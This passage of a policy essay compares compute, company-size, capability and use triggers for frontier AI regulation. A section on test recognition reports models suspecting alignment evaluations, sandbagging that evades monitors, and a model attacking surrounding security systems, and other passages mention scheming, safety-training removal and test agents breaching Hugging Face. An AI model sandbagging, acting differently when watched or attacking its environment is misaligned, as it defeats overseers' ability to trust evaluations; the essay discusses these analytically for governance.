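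### Why use it anyway

Pistillo and colleagues start their defence of compute thresholds with scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors fall predictably as its developer adds compute, data and parameters. Practical skills improve less smoothly. GPT-3 models could barely do arithmetic until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. Pistillo and colleagues reply that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. If nobody can predict which skills a larger model will have, regulators have a reason to examine the largest models before anyone has shown that they are dangerous.

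Compute is also easy to estimate before training and for outsiders to confirm, two of the merits Heim and Koessler listed. A developer that knows early that it will cross the threshold can secure its systems before there is a model to steal. The threshold spares most small firms and universities, because large training runs are expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop.

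In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) build on the point that a poorly fitting threshold matters less when the duty it triggers is light. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. A threshold that only decides which models a company must register would at worst make some firms fill in unnecessary forms. Casper and colleagues consider that burden negligible compared with what a government would learn about frontier models.

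Their argument deals well with harmless models that a threshold covers by mistake. It deals much less well with dangerous models that the threshold misses, and most of the loopholes are of that kind. If a government relied on a register that left out distilled models and small models run with a lot of inference compute, it might wrongly believe it was seeing the whole frontier.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds can miss risky models, because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and because many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued that a fixed threshold also encourages companies to design models that fall just under it but are no less dangerous.

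The repairs that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would solve part of this problem. With all of them in force, a developer would make separate adjustments for fine-tuning, distillation, enlargement and run-time use. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments that weren't designed for this purpose. The adjusted total would track capability better, but it would be harder for developers to predict and for regulators to check, and predictability and ease of checking were the main reasons for counting compute.

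### A first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds therefore want to use them as Heim and Koessler proposed, as a first filter, with safeguards then chosen based on test results. The EU's presumption comes close to this, since a provider can argue that its model should be exempt and the Commission can include a model that falls below the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues would also let regulators revise the threshold.

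One reason to set the compute threshold low is that a dangerous model below it goes unexamined, while the developer of a harmless model above it only has to pay for some tests. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a safety buffer because changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. By that estimate, a regulator worried about models as capable as a 10²⁶ training run would produce should start examining models at a threshold between 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵.

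A lower compute threshold gives regulators more models to examine. About 20 models appeared to be above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that observers expected tens more within months. The EU shifts some of this work to companies by requiring a provider that wants its model off the list to supply the evidence.

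## Rules triggered by who the developer is

Ball and Ramakrishnan came to favour rules based on a company's size or spending partly because of two models OpenAI released in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. These were o1, which reasons through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it because it took too little computation to train. OpenAI was one of a handful of companies at the frontier regardless of which model a regulator examined.

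### The billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute defines the work it covers as any activity meant to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, where the stated or foreseeable aim is a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. A company is a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the rule can apply to a company before that spending has produced a model.

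The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another, count only spending on computing power, or combine several tests. But a high figure would cover very few firms, since five to ten American companies build frontier systems. Companies change more slowly than models, so lawmakers would seldom need to revise the threshold. A legislator with no technical training can also understand a budget.

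The case for the proposal rests on a comparison between drugs and banks. US law mostly regulates medicines one product at a time. Developing a drug takes years, the process changes little from one year to the next, and once the pills leave the factory, almost nothing the manufacturer does can make them more dangerous. A bank's services continue for years, and a safe savings account can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. Many banking rules therefore depend on the bank's size and cover how it runs its business.

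A company that runs a chatbot resembles the bank because it keeps changing the model after release, and people keep finding new ways to trick the model, for example by hiding instructions on a web page that it will read. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After releasing the weights, the maker has about as little control over them as a drug company has over pills it has sold.

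Some risks come from the developer as a whole rather than from any one model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire a saboteur who disables its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch saboteurs. It might use a model only internally to trade on financial markets, and the danger would then depend partly on the company's other software and its staff. Two models can also be more dangerous together, as when a developer has a very capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has this information.

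Rules about companies also avoid the question of when a model counts as new. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a disclosure for every new model has to specify how big a change makes one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would also disclose any decision likely to add a serious risk. None of these duties would depend on where the company draws the lines between its models.

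### DeepSeek and the supermarket

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out about three weeks before this proposal, advises against most thresholds based on the developer. A test of company size may miss small companies, which can build influential and possibly dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small by headcount. It can also cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI, because total revenue and headcount don't separate a firm's AI work from the rest of its business.

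The California report warns against customary measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry. This does little to weaken the case for Ball and Ramakrishnan's billion-dollar trigger, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI. Their rule would cover OpenAI but not a supermarket chain with 300,000 staff and a customer-service chatbot.

DeepSeek is a harder case, and it is as much a problem for compute thresholds as for thresholds on company size. In its technical report on V3, a model released in December 2024, the company put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million in rented chip time, not counting earlier research and experiments. That earlier work could have cost many times as much and still left the company well below $1 billion. V3 would also have escaped a rule triggered by either a large budget or a large model, if the compute test were set at the EU's or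 California's threshold. It used about 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule could miss dangerous models behind the frontier, but argue that the leading companies would still need separate rules because some dangers, such as a model that schemes against its developer during training, may exist only in the most advanced systems. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use a powerful model, but those limits would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also invest heavily in protecting infrastructure, and admit that they have no "very good answer" to the remaining risk. This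 is a reasonable defence of a rule meant mainly to find out what the leading companies are doing, but a poor defence of relying on that rule to prevent a biological attack.

Research spending is also hard for outsiders to check. If an engineer at a company like Google works on both web search and a language model, the company's own accountants will be the first to decide how much of the engineer's salary counts. The California report warns about an earlier AI rule in New York that let firms judge for themselves whether it covered them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which nobody can tell whether a firm that discloses nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

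### Two tests in one law

Whether California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to a developer depends on training compute, and how much of it applies depends on revenue. *California SB 53* (2025), the statute's text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

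| | Any developer above 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties if revenue is above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | None | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year |
| Releasing a model | Publish a contact route, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
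| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| Use inside the company | None | Send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Staff who raise concerns | No gagging or retaliation, and a notice of their rights | Provide an anonymous reporting channel |
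| Public statements | No materially false claims about catastrophic risk | No materially false claims about following the safety plan |

The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals a serious incident breaks the law, but the state attorney general can't seek that penalty from it.

A company has to pass the compute test first, so the supermarket chain owes nothing under SB 53. Once a company passes, revenue from all its businesses counts. An oil company that trained a single model above 10²⁶ operations for its own use would be a large frontier developer even if the model earned nothing, while a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell would not be. Revenue serves one of the legislature's stated aims, to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", better than it measures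 danger. The legislature also acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it may then need to pass another law.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with SB 53 as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will also require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028.

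Suppose a start-up called Kestrel spends $1.2 billion a year, nearly all of it on general-purpose AI research. Its revenue was $300 million in 2026, and in March 2027 it releases a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. In California, Kestrel has to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents within 15 days and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It doesn't have to publish a safety plan or any assessment of catastrophic risk. In New York, it falls below the revenue threshold, so it doesn't have to produce a safety framework or report incidents within 72 hours.

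Kestrel then earns $700 million in 2027, and on January 1, 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer in California. If New York and Illinois also look at the previous year's revenue, and Illinois uses the same revenue threshold, Kestrel now needs a published safety plan and an auditor. It also has three days to report an incident to New York, compared with 15 days for California. Its research and its model may not have changed since December. Under the billion-dollar trigger, Kestrel would have been covered all along. California could close this gap, because its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to keep the "large" category aimed at "well-resourced" developers.

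### The federal proposal and its critics

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal law that would cover Kestrel from the start. It would apply to developers that both train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because only AI revenue counts, the oil company with its one model would not be covered unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may later want to add a threshold based on capabilities, because dangerous models may take less compute to train over time.

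The proposed duties go further than California's. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company supported the state transparency laws but no longer thinks transparency is enough. Its framework would require a risk report at least every six months and regular reviews by an independent evaluator. It also sets out ways for a government agency to block dangerous models.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. The next day David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, asked whether 10²⁵ FLOPs was still the frontier. In a post reproduced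 in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the threshold was about 100 times below the compute of leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small developers.

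Sacks is right that a threshold of 10²⁵ no longer picks out the most advanced models. Used alone, it would cover many developers that nobody would call frontier companies. But the June framework also tests company size, so a start-up with a model at 3 × 10²⁵, $40 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no obligations under it. Sacks's objection would hold if the draft bill had dropped the company test, but Cimino's description makes that unlikely.

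Sacks's better point is the word "eventually." AI companies' revenues are growing much faster than prices, so a revenue threshold that rises only with inflation will cover more companies each year. Anthropic proposes an annual review of the criteria, which would help only if the reviewers were willing to raise the figures. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Anthropic would be covered at any plausible threshold and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

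Safety advocates criticized the duties in the same draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could seek an order only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill could therefore cover a company but give the government little power to stop it.

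The draft would also displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, as Hashim notes, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. If the final bill kept the framework's company test and displaced state law for everyone, some developers could end up unregulated. For example, a company with a model trained using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $300 million in revenue and a $700 million research budget would lose its duties in California without gaining any federal ones.

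### Naming the companies

A government can also deal with companies by name instead of setting thresholds. AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

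A list makes it clear which companies are covered. Nobody has to count operations or decide which salaries are AI research, and the list can include a company like Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips. But a list covers a newcomer only when somebody adds it, and a voluntary list covers only companies that agree. Kestrel and DeepSeek aren't on it. A list also doesn't include the reasons for choosing its members, so a company left off can't tell what would get it added. US export law uses a similar published list, called the Entity List, for foreign organisations. A statute that imposed duties on named American companies would probably face a challenge as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids.

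### Subsidiaries and sister companies

Thresholds on company size give companies a reason to reorganise. A developer earning $900 million might split into three companies earning $300 million each. SB 53 would add their earnings together, because it counts a developer's affiliates, which include any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind older legal tools for dealing with evasion. For example, courts can "pierce the veil" of a company that is only a front and hold its owners responsible. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related firms, labour law can treat businesses run as one as a single employer, and bank regulators look for common control. Evasion would also be easy to spot, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

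SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but doesn't expressly combine their compute. One subsidiary could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and pass it to a sister company, which trains it with another 5 × 10²⁵. The model's total would be above the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither company would have used that much itself. A judge would have good grounds for rejecting this workaround, since the statute requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

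Influence without control is harder to deal with. A laboratory earning $300 million might depend on a trillion-dollar company for funding, chips and most of its customers. If the larger company doesn't control the laboratory, none of the larger company's revenue counts toward the laboratory's total.

### When the weights leave

Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the definition covers making a model available for others to modify or copy. The developer must publish its transparency report and report any critical safety incident it discovers, but it may never discover one because the model runs on other people's computers.

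A company that downloads a model usually takes on no duties under SB 53. On the most natural reading, a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A firm that fine-tunes a 2 × 10²⁶ model with another 10²⁴ operations would therefore not qualify, however large its revenue. Someone could argue that it does, because the statute counts the original training run toward a model's total. The EU's one-third test for fine-tuning would also exclude this firm.

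American companies already build on other firms' weights. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks says the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor took the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. He objects to proposals to label Chinese models as tainted by intellectual-property theft. He argues that once the weights are public, American firms can run them on their own machines without sending any data to China, and the result is "not a Chinese model anymore".

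A rule based on who first made the model would burden these start-ups for another company's actions, while a rule based on who holds it now would ignore whatever the original maker put into it. One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's arguments against rules on use is that a model's users can seldom detect dangerous properties that arose in training. A start-up that builds on downloaded weights may be no better able to detect them, and if it falls below the thresholds in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal and Anthropic's, neither would require it to check.

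## Rules triggered by what a system can do

Lawmakers worry about models that can do something dangerous, and they use training compute, revenue and research budgets as proxies for that ability. A capability-based rule applies to such models directly, regardless of who built them or how little computing power they used.

AI companies wrote rules triggered by capability before governments did. Their policies, known as safety frameworks, tie stated levels of capability to safeguards that the companies promise to have in place. The nonprofit METR first proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and eleven other companies have since followed, by GovAI's count in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

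### Building the trigger

A company worried that its model might help someone make a biological weapon goes through roughly five steps.

1. It names the capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if it can measure it and describe a plausible route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people couldn't cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to repair.
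2. It sets a level. "Knows some virology" would cover every textbook, so companies describe what the model would let somebody achieve, such as a novice producing a known weapon.
3. It chooses tests. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so testers use substitutes. For its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic used probing by experts, automated tests, and trials of how much the model helped people with a virology protocol.
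4. It tests on a schedule. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company tests a new frontier model before its first outside release. It tests a later version again if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.
5. It applies safeguards once a model reaches the level. These usually include filters that block dangerous requests, and tighter security so that nobody can steal the model and run it without the filters.

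Test scores indicate danger much more directly than a count of arithmetic operations does, but they are still proxies. A model that writes an excellent protocol may be little use to a novice who lacks the manual skill to carry it out.

### Biological weapons in three frameworks

The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July; OpenAI's framework of April 2025; and Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026. Each has two thresholds that cover biological weapons.

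| Company | Threshold | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Filters, exemptions for vetted users, constant attempts to break the safeguards, and security for the model |
| | Novel weapons: the model lets a well-funded team do without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of requests, and policy advice to governments |
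| OpenAI | High: the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering work without people | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked: the model helps people with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of significant harm | A review of the remaining risk before outside release |
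| | Critical: the model helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same review, with a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) |

Anthropic and OpenAI set their upper threshold at novel weapons. Google DeepMind sets its upper threshold by the scale of the harm, and its thresholds also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2026 it added the tracked level to catch serious risks that fall short of the critical level. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this an improvement, but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

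Anthropic's framework has changed the most. The company used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, it recommends security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but commits only to keeping its protections at least as strong as they are now. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice. That argument fairly defends the company's candour, but when a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic is now obliged to do less than it thinks safety requires.

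Google DeepMind makes a similar allowance. If another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google DeepMind can count that in favour of releasing its own model.

In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold to match the threat more closely, according to its changelog. Two weeks later it launched Claude Mythos 5, which it judged to be below the threshold, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By September, Anthropic still placed its newest model, Mythos 5.1, below the threshold, "with some uncertainty" (*System Card*, 2026). The rewording may simply have improved the threshold, but the same company writes the threshold, revises it and decides whether its own model has crossed it.

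A threshold can also work as intended while the safeguards fail. Anthropic has treated its recent models as able to help with known weapons, and filters are the main protection. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been missing from exchanges with contractors for 11 months.

### Astra's four weeks

OpenAI's model Astra crossed a threshold for hacking in the summer of 2026, and the company published more about the process than developers usually do. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

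OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and kept testing.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. On September 1 OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and released it two days later.

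The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but continued some work under tighter controls. When it announced that Astra was Critical, it also declared the model's safeguards sufficient. The trigger led OpenAI to add monitoring, train the model to refuse more requests and restrict its strongest hacking abilities, but nobody outside the company decided whether those changes were enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework itself.

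### Capabilities in law

The EU's AI Act also has a capability trigger, with training compute as a first filter. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so unlike the company thresholds, the trigger depends on how a model ranks against others. A model that could help a novice make a weapon might not meet it if several other models were far ahead, while a model with no dangerous skills could meet it by leading the field.

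When the European Commission designates a model itself, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how independently it works and what tools it can use
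- how many businesses and other users it has, with a presumption of high impact on the EU market at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

Only the test results measure capability directly. The parameters, data and compute describe how the developer built the model, and the user numbers indicate how far any harm would spread. This mix of criteria is useful because it lets the Commission designate a small distilled model that many businesses rely on, even though its training compute is far below the threshold.

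Capability levels appear in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must divide each major risk into tiers, define the tiers by capabilities they can measure, and include at least one tier that their model has not reached. The four risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four. The Code lets each company decide where a tier begins.

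California reached much the same arrangement. The July 2025 version of SB 53 listed four dangerous capabilities, including expert-level help with such weapons and evading the developer's control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted developers to publish capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them (*SB 53*, 2025). As enacted, the law requires a large developer's safety plan to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses them. In both places, a count of operations mostly determines which companies must write their own capability triggers.

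### Effort and timing

A model's score depends on how hard testers work to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. This can mean better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or more attempts. Suppose a model solves a difficult step in making a weapon 5% of the time. A tester who asks once will probably record a failure. One who asks 50 times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one right answer, though they would still have to recognise it.

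Even careful companies fall short when testing what their systems can do. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the tests were unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's abilities. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than its own testers do, and says its tests must therefore be conservative.

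Tests also become less informative as models improve. If a model fails an easy biology test, a company can be fairly confident that it won't help anyone build a weapon, but once it passes every easy test, the company needs slow, expensive trials with people to learn whether the skill matters in practice. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons, noted that the decision depended heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The latest automated test MCNAIR knew of dated from May.

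Capability tests can also come too late, because testers need at least a partly trained model, which a thief could already steal. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute so that tests would flag a model well before it became dangerous. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science couldn't support such a precise number. It also extended the usual interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that frequent tests left too little time for good ones. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level of capability. Any such margin can fail if a model gains a skill suddenly.

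Tests for dangerous capabilities can themselves cause damage. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved.

### Models that recognise a test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These evaluations test behaviour by putting a model in a situation where it could lie, cheat or break a rule, and seeing whether it does.

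This matters more for some tests than for others. For example, a learner who drives well with an examiner in the car has shown that they can drive, but their driving that day is much weaker evidence of whether they will speed next week, because they knew somebody was watching.

The 96% figure is a serious problem for behaviour tests because it means good results can't establish how Mythos 5.2 would behave if it didn't suspect a test. The figure doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better.

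Capability tests are more reliable, since knowing that it is being tested can't give a model a skill it lacks. If Astra breaks into a hardened browser during a test, it has that ability. Failures are weaker evidence, because a model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Capability triggers depend heavily on failures, since a company doesn't apply its strongest safeguards when a model appears unable to do the dangerous thing.

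OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes tests in which the model, when pushed to evade monitoring, could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on evaluations without the monitors noticing. The company reported no sign that Astra does so unprompted. For a model that does, OpenAI's framework sensibly calls for either finding a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate.

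Test awareness is most damaging at the next stage, when a company decides whether its safeguards are enough. That decision often depends on what a model will do as well as what it can do. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The model before Astra tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may simply be better behaved, but a model that recognised these opportunities as a test would also have scored zero. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

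### The reward for not looking

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different objection. If a dangerous finding is what brings the duties, a developer does better not to find anything.

Suppose two laboratories have equally capable models. One pays for months of biology trials, finds that its model helps novices, and has to build filters, tighten security and delay its release. The other runs a short automated quiz, finds nothing alarming and releases its model that week. A rule triggered by capability has then penalised the first laboratory for being thorough, while the second has avoided the same requirements through weak elicitation, without needing to lie or hide anything.

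One reply is to require testing from developers chosen on other grounds. The EU does this for models with systemic risk, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous capability in them, and California requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. These rules stop developers from skipping the tests, but developers can still do them badly.

Outside checks are meant to deal with bad testing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The Assembly committee wanted yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law doesn't require them. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the company's oversight trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research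 and omits important information. But the policy sets strict conditions for reviewers, who may have no financial interest in the company and must have the trust's approval.

The most direct reply is to reverse the default, so that the duties apply unless the developer can show that the model lacks the capability. Since 2024 Anthropic has required an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Under that default, a laboratory that tested its model with only a short quiz would have to treat the model as dangerous until it had better evidence. The developer would still have a reason to accept weak evidence of safety, so the reversed default works best when someone else decides how much evidence is enough.

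### From the model to its users

In April 2026 Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

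The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic therefore relied on its own judgment when it restricted the model. This shows that a company can respond to a danger its framework left out, but an outsider could not have predicted the restriction from reading the framework.

The arrangement has since become routine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model released under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI likewise gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and planned to widen access for defenders later.

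The rule is still triggered by a finding about what the model can do, but it now restricts who may use the model, much as heavy lorries require a special licence. The company must check who is asking. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes applying this approach generally, with regulators rather than developers deciding who may use systems in each tier. A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field and purpose, and whichever of these indicated the highest tier would prevail, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the open tier by labelling it educational.

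Toh and Jain would also keep frontier models from being downloadable, because a developer can't check the users of a copy it no longer controls. Filters offer little protection once a model has been downloaded. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 of computing.

Checks on a hosted model also hinder some people with good reasons to ask. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A virologist studying a vaccine and a person planning an attack might send the same request, and a test of the model's capabilities can't show which of them sent it.

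## Rules triggered by how a system is used

Under a use-based rule, regulators have to decide which purposes matter and how large a part the system must play, and then find out who is using it that way. They don't have to count operations or test for dangerous skills.

### Bans and high-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act bans some uses outright. Article 5 originally listed eight, and those bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the timeline in Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The banned uses include inferring emotions at work and in schools, manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, exploiting somebody's age or disability, predicting from a personality profile alone that a person will commit a crime, and building face databases by indiscriminate scraping.

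A 2026 amendment added two more bans, one on using AI to generate sexual content of people without their consent and one on using it to generate child sexual abuse material, according to *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, by the law firm Garrigues. Both were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

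Annex III of the Act lists uses that are lawful but "high-risk". It groups them into eight areas, each with narrower entries: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The employment entries include systems for recruiting people, such as those that place targeted job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The essential services entries include credit scoring, so the lender's scorecard is high-risk if it counts as AI, but a program that only looks for financial fraud is not.

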